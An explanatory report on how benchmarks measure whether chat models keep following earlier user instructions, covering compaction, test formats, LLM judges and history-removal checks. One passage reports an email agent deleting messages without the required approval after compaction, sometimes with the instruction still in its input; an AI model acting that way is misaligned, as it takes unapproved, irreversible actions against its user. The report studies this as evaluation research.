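# Measuring whether a language model's replies stay tied to earlier user instructions

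## What it means for a reply to be tied to earlier turns

Multi-turn instruction following is the ability of a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to keep acting on what a user said earlier in a conversation. Users often state a preference once, near the start, and expect it to hold, such as answering in French, keeping replies short, or suggesting nothing with meat. A reply is tied to an earlier turn when that turn limits which replies are acceptable and the reply stays within those limits. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test conversations with a scoring rule, to measure how often this happens. Benchmarks differ in how they run the conversation and what they score.

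### A conversation about dinners

Suppose a user starts a conversation by asking for help with a week of dinners, mentions having a nut allergy, and asks for every answer to stay under 60 words. The model lists seven dinners in 45 words. The user then asks for a dessert to go with Saturday's meal.

A *turn* is one message from the user or the model. The conversation has three turns so far, and the reply about dessert will be turn 4. A *round* is a user turn and the reply to it. Benchmark papers often use "turn" to mean a round, so a "50-turn" conversation may contain 100 messages. The *history* is every turn before the reply being scored, including the model's list of dinners. A *constraint* is a checkable requirement on a reply, such as a word limit or a forbidden ingredient.

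The 60-word limit is a *standing instruction*, meaning that the user intends it to apply to all later replies until they change it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "side constraint" in nearly the same way, as an instruction that stays in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. The paper also gives a useful test, which is whether removing the instruction leaves the task the same but changes which replies are acceptable.

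The allergy is a *user fact*. The user mentioned it without asking for anything, so the model has to infer the constraint that the dessert must contain no nuts. It also has to infer that the allergy is irrelevant to a question about oven temperatures. Unlike the word limit, which the user can lift in one sentence, the allergy stays true whatever the user asks for next.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether a model uses facts the user mentioned earlier and whether it keeps following the user's explicit rules. In one item from the first category, "inference memory", a user looking for a restaurant in Chicago mentions a girlfriend's nut allergies and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. By design, the last user turn in this category never asks for the fact directly, as "does my girlfriend have nut allergies" would. Items in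 the second category, "instruction retention", open with a rule for the whole conversation. In one, a user organising a children's film festival asks the model never to recommend a film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.

A reply at turn 4 can meet either the word limit or the allergy requirement while failing the other. For example, a 35-word description of an almond tart is within the limit but unsuitable for the user's allergy. A 200-word recipe for lemon sorbet is suitable for the allergy but too long.

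### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model has no memory of its own between turns. Each time the user sends a message, the application submits the whole transcript, and the model generates a reply from it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI also describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. It will store a conversation for developers who prefer to send only the newest message, but it still bills all the earlier text as input.

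Many applications also include a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the developer that applies from the first turn on. Writing *s* for the system prompt, *u* for user turns and *r* for replies, the reply in round *k* is

r_k = M(s, u_1, r_1, …, u_{k−1}, r_{k−1}, u_k)

where M is the model. The dessert reply is r_2, and the model generates it from s, u_1, r_1 and u_2. The word limit sits in u_1. If the reply runs to 200 words, the instruction was in the input all the same, a few lines above the question. A person who forgets an instruction no longer has it to hand, and that is a poor description of this failure.

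There are exceptions, which matter more as conversations get longer. Every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for the input and output of a single request. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit as up to a million tokens for current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation outgrows the window, the application can truncate it. OpenAI offers a setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where a first-turn instruction sits. Under the default setting, the request fails with an error.

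The other common remedy is *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the older turns. Claude's chat application does this automatically for many paying users when a conversation nears the limit, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The summary may omit the instruction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarising prompt when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

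Wang and colleagues measured how often compressing a conversation history removes a standing instruction. They placed an instruction in the first user turn of histories about 100,000 tokens long, compressed the histories by several methods, and checked whether the result still contained it. The methods kept 17% of the instructions on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved practically none. The everyday-chat histories were somewhat artificial because the researchers stitched each one together from an average of about 128 separate excerpts, and a summary could reasonably treat a rule from the first excerpt as out of date. But instructions were also lost in more natural material. For 126 instructions that came with real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

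They also ran a smaller experiment with an AI agent that had access to an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act without approval. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user restated the instruction right after compaction, the number fell to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent had the instruction in its input and deleted emails anyway. To interpret a failure, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the instruction was still in the input, as it nearly always is in a test of a few short turns.

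### Common ground

Long before chat models existed, psychologists and philosophers of language studied how people keep track of what they have already settled in a conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare joint activities such as conversation to a piano duet, in which the players must coordinate on content (the same Mozart piece) and process (entrances, loudness, tempo). Both kinds of coordination require *common ground*, which they define as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. *Grounding* is the joint work of building common ground and keeping it up to date, including repairing misunderstandings. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but this becomes common ground only once the belief is mutual. After turn 1 of the dinner conversation, the user probably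 treats the word limit as common ground, although the replies are the user's only evidence that it is. Grounding in this sense is different from basing an answer on supplied documents. It also differs from linking words to things in the physical or visual world, which Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, call symbol grounding.

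### Three test formats

An evaluator who wants to score turn 4 has to decide where turns 1 to 3 come from. There are three usual answers.

| Format | Who writes the user turns | Who writes the earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | The test's authors, in advance | The test's authors or another model, in advance |
| Scripted user | The test's authors, in advance | The tested model, live |
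| Simulated user | A program, in response to each reply | The tested model, live |

In the **fixed transcript** format, the evaluator gives every model the same history and scores only the last reply. This is the oldest format. *SimulatorArena* (2025) recounts that before large language models, evaluators gave a system a human-written history and assessed a single response. The format works with today's models because the developer supplies the history, and Anthropic's interface accepts earlier replies that Claude never wrote. MultiChallenge uses it, with 273 conversations of at most ten turns. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) extended that benchmark to recorded speech in *Audio MultiChallenge*, and kept the fixed format so that every model faces an identical context, which makes the comparison fair and reproducible. The format also needs only one generated reply per item. However, it doesn't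 test how the model would have behaved before the last turn. A model that would have exceeded the word limit at turn 2 starts turn 4 with a compliant 45-word answer in its history that it did not write. Scoring a single reply also doesn't measure how adherence changes over a conversation.

**Scripted user.** Here the user's messages stay fixed and the model answers each one live. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, built 1,400 conversations of 50 rounds this way. A language model wrote 50 questions for each of 200 invented personas, and templates inserted constraints at chosen points, among them "All responses must be snarky." Every model gets the same words from the user, and its own earlier replies, good and bad, accumulate in its input as they would in real use. Because the evaluator can score every reply, the result is a curve over 50 rounds. (When the history exceeds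 a model's context length, Canaverde and colleagues pass it only a sliding window, so an early constraint may then be gone.)

The weakness of a script is that it can't adapt to the model's replies. If the model responds to the request for dinners by asking whether the user eats fish, the scripted user asks for dessert regardless. Gosai and colleagues call this conversation drift, and they rejected the format because of it. Once a reply departs from the one the script assumed, the next user message and the criteria for scoring the answer may no longer make sense. Drift probably affects SEQUOR's open-ended questions less than it would affect a request to change the second item on a list.

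A simulated user is a second language model that plays the user and reacts to what the tested model wrote. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator writes a first message from a scenario description, the tested model answers, and the simulator writes its next message from the scenario and the conversation so far. This repeats until a stop signal or a limit of six rounds. The simulator, its prompts and its settings stay the same for all tested models.

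Using a simulated user holds the user's character and aims constant, but not the user's words. Two models that answer the opening message differently will face different second messages, and the simulator can also make mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, found that an unconstrained simulator could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong moment. They had one component read the tested model's reply and record what it did, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and another component put that move into words. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulators with real users and found that simulators struggle to reproduce the friction real people bring to a conversation, which could make scores overly optimistic.

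Chen and colleagues ran several formats on the same 200 test cases, and three of them gave similar results. Models passed 32.5% when they saw a fixed history and wrote only the last reply, 35.0% with replayed user turns, and 36.5% with the reactive simulator, so the widest gap was eight cases. Models passed 43.5% in a fourth format, which stated each piece of information through a fixed template, probably because the templates made the requirements more explicit than a conversing user does.

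The effect on individual verdicts is larger than the averages show. Chen and colleagues took cases that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulator. They then gave the failing model the passing model's full history and asked only for the last reply. It passed in 62.5% of these cases. When the passing model received the failing model's history, 60.4% of passes turned into failures. When a model received its own earlier history, none of the verdicts changed. The researchers chose these cases because the two models had disagreed, so the rates do not carry over to a whole benchmark. They do suggest that results from a fixed transcript depend partly on which model wrote it.

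Evidence from machine translation is more favourable to the cheap formats. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared scripted with live conversations for systems that interpret between two speakers. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all in favour of the live version, and the scripted runs cost a fraction as much. But an interpreter has little influence on what the speakers want to say next. The TurnFlow results seem the better guide for tasks where the model has much more influence, such as helping to plan a week of dinners.

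### How evaluators decide whether a reply passes

A program can count the words at turn 4, but checking whether the dessert contains nuts requires reading the reply. Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies. The judge can work from the transcript, or it can answer a *rubric question*, a yes-or-no question written for one test item, whose answer determines whether the reply passes. For the dessert item in MultiChallenge, the question is whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. The judge needs only the final reply to answer it, because the question's writer has already read the history and worked out what the reply must do. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues chose this method after judges that worked from the raw transcript agreed poorly with human raters.

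SEQUOR scores every reply. The judge checks the *active instructions* one by one. These are the instructions in force at that turn, after all additions, replacements and cancellations. A reply succeeds only if it satisfies all of them, and *per-turn accuracy* is the share of conversations in which the reply at a given turn succeeds.

Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a nut-free dessert in 61 words fails just as an almond tart in 200 words does. Gosai and colleagues wrote 1,712 rubric questions for 452 spoken conversations. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, satisfied 82.54% of the criteria in an average item but satisfied every criterion in only 54.65% of items.

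## Relevance, coherence and adherence: three properties of a reply

SEQUOR and Audio MultiChallenge record whether a reply met a list of requirements. In older dialogue research, raters mostly judged whether a reply was relevant or coherent, and current evaluation software still reports those scores alongside scores for following instructions. A good score on one property is weak evidence of a good score on the others, because evaluators use different material to judge each.

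### What the evaluator compares the reply with

*Relevance* is whether a reply addresses the user's latest message. *Coherence* is whether it fits the conversation so far, without contradictions or unexplained breaks. *Adherence* is whether it satisfies the active instructions. With u_k for the user's latest message and r_k for the reply, as before, these are three functions:

relevance = R(u_k, r_k)

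coherence = C(h_k, r_k), where h_k = (u_1, r_1, …, u_{k−1}, r_{k−1}, u_k)

adherence = A(I_k, r_k)

Here h_k is the history and I_k is the set of constraints that the active instructions place on the reply. Let c_i(r_k) be 1 if the reply meets constraint *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for *n* constraints,

A(I_k, r_k) = c_1(r_k) × c_2(r_k) × … × c_n(r_k)

which is SEQUOR's all-or-nothing scoring in symbols. Relevance and coherence usually come in degrees, and raters often score them from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 5.

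I_k excludes the request for a dessert, even though that request is itself an instruction. If I_k included it, every irrelevant reply would fail on adherence too. The removal test from Wang and colleagues excludes the request because removing it leaves no task, whereas removing the word limit leaves the task unchanged. This report also counts the constraint that the allergy implies, so I_k for the dessert reply contains both "under 60 words" and "no nuts". An evaluator who counted only explicit instructions would pass some replies that fail under this definition.

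The inputs overlap because the latest message is part of the history, which the evaluator has to read to work out which instructions are active. The history also helps the evaluator understand the latest message, since "Saturday's meal" is unclear without the list of dinners. The functions still behave differently when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. If the user had never set a word limit, a nut-free answer of 150 words would pass on adherence instead of failing. Its relevance would be the same, because the limit was never part of the latest message.

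### Four replies to the dessert request

Suppose the model put lasagne on Saturday in its list of dinners and recommended a light dessert after it. The user now asks for the dessert, and four models give different replies.

| Reply | Relevant? | Coherent? | Adherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baklava, in 30 words | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A nut-free tart, in 150 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reminder of the allergy, with no dessert | No | Yes | Yes |
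| Sticky toffee pudding in 40 words, "because lasagne needs a heavy dessert" | Yes | No | Yes |

The last three replies each fail on exactly one property, which shows that having two of the properties doesn't guarantee the third. The tart is relevant and coherent but not adherent. The allergy reminder is short, contains no nuts and agrees with everything said so far, but it isn't relevant because it doesn't suggest a dessert. The pudding answers the question and meets both constraints, but it isn't coherent because it contradicts the model's advice from turn 2.

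Raters could reasonably disagree about two of the entries. Baklava normally contains nuts, so the first reply fails on adherence despite its length. It may also be incoherent, depending on how broadly raters interpret "fits the conversation". The reply doesn't explicitly contradict the user's allergy, but recommending baklava implies that the user can eat it.

The allergy reminder raises a similar question, because ignoring a request is arguably a break in the conversation. An evaluator can settle this in the scoring instructions. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, has an LLM judge give two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current user utterance and one for consistency with the model's own previous statements. The instructions for the consistency score tell the judge to disregard relevance. Under those rules the reminder fails on relevance and passes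 on consistency, as in the table.

### How dialogue researchers have used the words

Before ChatGPT, chatbot researchers used the same words to mean different things. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on open-domain chatbots and found 21 differently worded qualities that human raters had scored. Eleven of the 21 appeared in only one paper. Two papers used "coherence", one to mean that a reply was relevant to the input and the other to mean that the whole dialogue was fluent, with no irrelevant or illogical responses. Another paper used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical.

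The way researchers collected ratings may have encouraged this. In 16 of the 20 papers, raters read an excerpt from a conversation between people, with only the last turn written by the system. Raters talked to the system themselves in only two papers. Finch and Choi point out that coherence among a system's replies is hard to judge when the excerpt contains only one of them. Raters are then left to judge something close to relevance.

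Finch and Choi proposed eight qualities to replace the 21. They folded coherence into relevance, defined as being "on-topic with the immediate dialogue history", and kept consistency as a separate quality for whether a reply contradicts other information known about the system. None of the eight is about following instructions, although "engagingness" includes meeting conversational goals that the user implies. This is understandable because these systems mostly made conversation and their users rarely gave them rules to follow.

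*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) includes a rating called "Maintains Context", which measures whether a response is a valid continuation of the conversation. A reply scores 1 if it drastically changes the topic or ignores the history, and 3 if it is on topic and strongly acknowledges the history. In the paper's example of a 1, one speaker says that there is no star in their religion and asks about the other person, who answers that it's funny the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. The rating mixes relevance with part of coherence. It doesn't cover contradictions or instructions, so the 150-word tart reply and the sticky toffee pudding reply could both score 3.

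The second scheme, FED, separates relevance from coherence. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had five crowd workers rate each of 124 conversations on 18 qualities. Workers judged the relevance of each reply separately, but rated the whole conversation for coherence and good flow, and for the consistency of the information the system gave.

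The results suggest that relevance and coherence are distinct. The conversations came from two chatbots, Mitsuku and Meena, and from people playing the part of the system. Mitsuku averaged 2.80 out of 3 for relevance, slightly above the human average of 2.74, but only 2.20 for coherence, against 2.94 for the humans. Apparently, Mitsuku's replies suited the messages they answered, but its conversations didn't hold together. The comparison is a little uneven, because workers rated only three replies per conversation for relevance but the entire conversation for coherence.

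### How well raters agreed

Mehri and Eskenazi reported agreement as a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when raters put the items in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Scheme and quality | Answer options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| USR, Maintains Context (Topical-Chat conversations) | 1 to 3 | 0.56 |
| USR, Maintains Context (PersonaChat conversations) | 1 to 3 | 0.61 |
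| FED, relevant | No, somewhat, yes | 0.75 |
| FED, coherent | No, somewhat, yes | 0.81 |
| FED, consistent | No, yes | 0.56 |

FED's agreement figures are higher than USR's, but they were calculated differently. For USR, the researchers compared raters in pairs. For FED, they first discarded outlying ratings and then compared each remaining rating with an average for the same question, which tends to give higher numbers. The choice of method can change the result a great deal. In *Relevance in Dialogue*, Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022) cite relevance ratings for film dialogue in which agreement was 0.86 between the closest ratings and 0.42 between ratings picked at random.

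The comparison is fairer within FED, where raters agreed less about consistency than about relevance or coherence. Mehri and Eskenazi think the lack of a "somewhat" option probably contributed to the lower agreement.

Reusing the same questions doesn't guarantee the same agreement between judges. The organisers of the ninth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, had judges rate 2,200 conversations on FED's whole-conversation qualities. *FineD-Eval* (2022) reports that these judges agreed much less than FED's did on every quality. In *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that agreement on the ratings for the eleventh challenge was "near random" until they restricted the work to a pool of annotators used for language evaluation tasks.

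One response was to ask raters about specific behaviours. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) replaces rating scales with 16 yes-or-no labels, one of which records whether a reply inappropriately repeats information from earlier in the dialogue. The paper's hypothesis was that these labels would be more reliable than scales. If they are, the reason is probably that each label describes something narrow, rather than the yes-or-no format, which FED's consistency question also used. Rubric questions in benchmarks such as MultiChallenge are narrower still, since each is written for one test item.

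### Automatic metrics and what they learn

Human ratings matter beyond the papers that collected them, because researchers use them to check automatic metrics. The eleventh DSTC asked teams to build metrics whose scores would match human ratings. It defined relevance for single replies in Finch and Choi's words, and coherence for whole dialogues as good conversation flow. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), which describes an entry to the competition, writes the scoring of single replies as

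f(c, r) → s

where *c* is the earlier conversation, *r* is the reply and *s* is the score. An instruction from turn 1 would be somewhere inside *c*, but there is no separate input for the active instructions, and the competition had no rating for obeying them. A metric could match the human scores perfectly and still miss a broken word limit. The baseline that Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues supplied had no such input either. Half of its score measured how similar the reply was to the last sentence before it, and the other half estimated how probable the reply was given the conversation.

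Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested existing metrics against human relevance ratings on four datasets. They observe that people sometimes call relevance "context coherence", and some of the metrics they tested conflated relevance with coherence. One relevance metric's stated target was a "coherent response", which also had to be lexically diverse.

GRADE, a metric designed for coherence, correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.61 and 0.70 on two datasets but at 0.00 on a third, the USR data. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz say uneven performance is to be expected, because relevance and coherence "will not always align". But GRADE's results are weak evidence that the two properties differ, because metrics designed for relevance were just as erratic, and so some of the variation must come from poor metrics. One relevance metric reached 0.65 on the dataset published with it and fell to −0.24 on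 the USR data, where it tended to give higher scores to replies that people thought less relevant.

Papers still use these labels inconsistently. *PMIScore* (2026) presents a metric for engagement and supports it by reporting a high correlation with the DSTC relevance ratings, although the organisers had collected a separate rating for engagement and likeability over whole conversations. The correlation shows that the metric tracks relevance, but not that it tracks engagement, since a relevant answer can still be dull.

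LLM judges have the same problem, because a judge scores whatever its prompt describes. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes two judge prompts for scoring coherence. One defines coherence as internal consistency and logical structure within the reply. The other defines it as coherence with the immediate user prompt, which amounts to relevance. Both give the judge only the user's prompt and the reply, so the judge can't detect that the sticky toffee pudding contradicts earlier advice. *Model vs. User* (2026) does give its judge the earlier conversation, but instructs it to score form and ignore content. Under those instructions, a single grammatical and logical sentence can score between 85 and 100 out of 100 even if it is wrong or unhelpful, so the baklava reply would score well.

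### Definitions in current evaluation software

Developers who test their own chat applications often get these scores from ready-made software. By default, Microsoft's Agent Framework runs evaluators for relevance, coherence and task adherence, which seem to match the three properties above.

Microsoft's definitions only partly match this distinction. *Built-in evaluators* defines relevance with respect to the user's query. *General purpose evaluators* defines coherence as the logical and orderly presentation of ideas in a response, but also says that a coherent response "directly addresses the question", so the allergy reminder could lose marks for coherence as well as relevance. The standard coherence evaluator takes only a query and a response, and developers have to switch on a conversation-level mode to check the flow across turns. The definition of the fluency evaluator also lists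 coherence as one of the things it measures.

Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* describes task adherence as following rules, procedures and policy constraints, judged from the system message and prior steps. This is close to adherence as defined here, but with more emphasis on the developer's instructions than on the user's. The evaluator accepts the query as a plain string or a full conversation. If a developer supplies only the string "Suggest a dessert for Saturday", the judge's input lacks the 60-word limit, so the judge has no basis for failing the 150-word reply about a tart.

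Even one company's documentation can define the same metric name in two ways. According to the documentation for DeepEval, the company's open-source testing library, *Turn Relevancy* uses an LLM judge that reads each reply with a sliding window of recent turns, ten by default, and a reply can fail for ignoring context from several turns ago. According to the documentation for Confident AI, the company's commercial platform, the *Turn Relevancy* judge compares each reply with the previous user turn. The baklava reply could fail the first version for ignoring the allergy, but the judge in the second version would have no reason to fail it. Even with the sliding window, the judge can no longer see a standing instruction once enough turns have passed.

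A developer comparing two products therefore needs to know what text each judge receives, which the name of the score doesn't reveal.

### Is adherence just a kind of coherence?

Someone could accept all these examples and still object that adherence isn't a separate property. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reply is coherent only if it fits what the conversation has established.
2. By turn 4, the conversation has established that answers should stay under 60 words.
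3. A reply of 150 words doesn't fit that limit.
4. The reply is therefore incoherent, and so is any other reply that breaks an active instruction.

The argument has some appeal. Users probably treat their instructions as common ground, as premise 2 requires, and a person who set a word limit may well find a long answer jarring. The active instructions also come from the history or the system prompt, so a judge who reads everything has all the information needed to score adherence.

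The argument's weak point is the word "fit", which can be read in two ways. In the rating schemes above, a reply fits if it stays on topic, follows logically and doesn't contradict what came before. Premise 3 is then false, because an instruction is neither true nor false, and a long answer can disobey it without contradicting it. "Fit" could also include doing what the user asked, which would make premise 3 true. But premise 1 would then make adherence part of the definition of coherence, and we could no longer infer from the conclusion what coherence scores measure.

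A model can also break a rule in every turn of a fluent, consistent conversation. Suppose a model receives the snarkiness rule from Canaverde and colleagues and gives 50 accurate, polite answers. Each one addresses the question, none contradicts another, and the tone never changes, yet adherence is 0 in all 50 rounds. A snarky answer in round 51 would follow the rule but seem out of place. The model's own replies are part of the history, so after enough violations, a coherent continuation may be another violation.

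Coherence scores would miss this. *Style Amnesia* (2025) studies spoken models that lose a speaking style over a conversation, and separately measures coherence on a five-point scale. A reply scores 5 if it is closely tied to the other speaker's statements, logically sound and good at moving the conversation forward. The scale doesn't cover style, so a model could lose the style completely and still score 5.

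The argument works best, and the two properties overlap most, when an instruction has become, or is based on, a statement that someone made. If the model had answered turn 1 with "Sure, I'll stay under 60 words", a later 150-word reply would contradict the model's own statement, which is the kind of failure that self-contradiction tests are designed to detect. The allergy also fits, because it is a fact about the user and recommending baklava implies something that conflicts with it.

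*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models that developed research ideas over several turns under fixed constraints while the user put pressure on them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 restated the constraints correctly but broke at least one of them in its work in 7.9% of the pressured conversations, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 93.4%. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave a higher rate for every model, so the exact figures depend on the judge. A defender of the argument could fairly call these models incoherent, since what they said about the rules doesn't match what they did. But to detect the mismatch, a judge has to check the work against each constraint, which is how evaluators measure adherence.

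### When obeying a rule leaves the question unanswered

A reply can also follow an instruction so rigidly that it stops being useful. Suppose the user next asks for the complete sorbet recipe, with quantities and every step, and the model answers, "The complete recipe would exceed your 60-word limit." This reply is coherent, and it adheres to the earlier instructions because it has only eight words and includes no nuts, but it doesn't give the user the recipe.

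Most people would take the request for a complete recipe as permission to exceed the limit this once. If the evaluator agrees, the limit is no longer an active instruction, and a 200-word recipe passes on all three properties. If the evaluator disagrees, the model can still offer a very short version and ask whether the user wants more. In either case, the refusal gets full marks for adherence, though it is probably the least helpful option.

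In the extreme case, an empty reply satisfies both a word limit and a request to avoid nuts. A model can easily meet any limit or prohibition by saying less. A rule that requires something, such as a snarky tone, is harder to satisfy this way. A benchmark made up mainly of limits and prohibitions could therefore give evasive models high scores unless it also checks that replies answer the question.

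An assistant is sometimes right not to answer a question. For example, a bank may tell its support assistant to discuss only banking, and a customer may then ask it for a lasagne recipe. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, which documents the evaluators in Amazon's agent platform, lists separate scores for following system instructions, addressing the user's query and refusals. If the assistant politely declines, it should score well for following instructions and badly for addressing the query, and the refusal detector should flag the reply. Averaging the scores would penalise the assistant for doing what the bank wanted.

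## Does a test require the earlier turns at all?

A test conversation can have many turns even when a model needs only the last one to answer well. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that replies stay tied to earlier turns. *Context dependence* is how much a good reply requires the conversation history. Evaluators can estimate it by having a model answer the same message twice, once with the full history and once without, and comparing the scores.

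### The history-removal check

In the earlier notation, the usual reply in round *k* is M(s, u_1, r_1, …, u_k), and the reply without history is M(s, u_k). For any scoring rule,

contribution of the history = average score with history − average score without it

Only the tested model's input changes, and the judge's stays the same.

Suppose 100 test conversations open with a request to keep every answer under 60 words. Each ends with a question that makes sense alone, such as how to poach an egg. A model might produce these (invented) results:

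| Replies that pass | With history | Current message only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Stays under 60 words | 80 | 15 | 65 |

The history adds 65 percentage points to adherence but nothing to relevance, so the choice of measure determines whether the same conversations look heavily dependent on their history or independent of it. The 15 short replies in the third column passed by luck.

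Averaging can also dilute the effect. If only 20 of the 100 conversations had included the word limit, the difference in adherence across the whole set would have been 13 points. This dilution occurred in *MDIA*, where Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's system on a set of clinical questions. Supplying the full history raised the score by 5 or 6 points, depending on the grader, and the whole gain came from the 115 of 525 cases that had earlier turns.

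A difference near zero can mean either that the items can be answered without the history or that the model fails to use it. In the second case, a model might recommend baklava whether or not the allergy is in its input, even though the allergy determines which desserts are acceptable. Reading the items or repeating the check with a stronger model helps distinguish the two cases.

A large difference needs care too, because removing the history also makes the input much shorter. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) controlled for this in *TPBench*, using two collections of conversations in which users arrange services such as hotels and trains and change a detail along the way. A model was then asked for the current value of that detail. With the full conversation, it was right 67.2% of the time on one collection and 80.1% on the other. When the researchers deleted the turn with the change and every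 other turn that stated the answer, accuracy fell to 7.0% and 1.9%. When they instead deleted the same number of irrelevant turns by the same speakers, accuracy was 64.8% and 81.1%. The missing information therefore caused the fall, and the shorter input had almost no effect.

### From early dialogue systems to MT-Bench

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered the conversation history in ten ways for small neural dialogue systems on four datasets. They measured the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds the actual next reply harder to predict. On everyday conversations, one system's perplexity of 28.73 rose by 3.28 when it was given only the last utterance, and by 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the words inside every utterance. They concluded that such systems leave much of the available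 information unused. The effect was larger in a game where two speakers work out which friend they have in common. There, cutting the history to the last utterance raised the same type of system's perplexity from 10.63 to about 31.

MT-Bench, published in 2023, became a standard test of chat models. It has two rounds, and an LLM judge scores each reply out of 10. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, ran GPT-3.5-turbo on it with and without the first round in the input. The second-round score was 7.81 with the first round and 7.80 without it.

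This is surprising because MT-Bench's second question is supposed to ask the model to refine or build on its previous answer. Han concludes that GPT-3.5-turbo seems to treat each instruction independently and that MT-Bench can be solved from the latest round alone. The first conclusion is about the model and the second is about the test, and a single pair of averages can't distinguish between them. The history might also have helped on some questions and hurt on others, or the judge might have been too lenient with replies that ignored the first round. In any of these cases, GPT-3.5-turbo's second-round score is not evidence that it used the first round. A developer would have to repeat the check before treating a newer model's score as such evidence.

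Han has similar doubts about other multi-turn benchmarks. In three of the four tasks in MT-Eval, a new instruction either doesn't rely on the previous response or only follows up on it. Han designed an alternative, MultiTurnInstruct, with about 1,100 conversations in nine tasks where later instructions depend on earlier ones. In one task, the user states a dietary preference in the first round and at the end asks for, say, the lowest-calorie recipe on a list. The correct answer is the lowest-calorie recipe that fits the diet, and a program checks for an exact match.

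A design like this can still include items that a model can answer without the earlier turns. If the lowest-calorie recipe on the list is also vegan, a model that was never given the word "vegan" will still choose it. Applying the removal check to each item would identify these cases.

### Real conversations with most of the history removed

Benchmark authors choose how much their conversations depend on earlier turns, and real conversations may differ. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 200 real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM. Each had five to ten rounds, and the topics included coding, mathematics, science, business, education and creative writing.

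Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 each answered the user's messages again, both with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. In the main experiment, the earlier replies in their input came from the original chatbot.

GPT-5 judged the replies. From the second round on, it compared each reply a model wrote from a reduced history with that model's full-history reply. It saw the whole conversation and picked a winner or declared a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic. The researchers randomised the order of the two replies. One of them also scored 80 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 74 for quality and 75 for staying on topic.

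| Input besides the current message | Comparable in quality | Comparable in staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user turns, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| The previous user turn and reply only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user turns, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The first two versions often kept quality "comparable" with about an eighth of the context. That standard is fairly generous, because it includes cases where the full history won more often, as long as the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

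One of Huang and colleagues' explanations is that many messages in the middle of a conversation don't refer back to anything. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of user turns after the first as self-contained requests, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film." Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier response ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% referred back without concrete feedback ("Reflect on your response"). For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the model's earlier replies helped most with the two kinds of follow-up and made little difference for self-contained requests.

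Some follow-ups also need less history than they seem to. When a user gives a specification and then corrects it, the user's messages often contain everything the model needs, so it can start again without seeing its first attempt.

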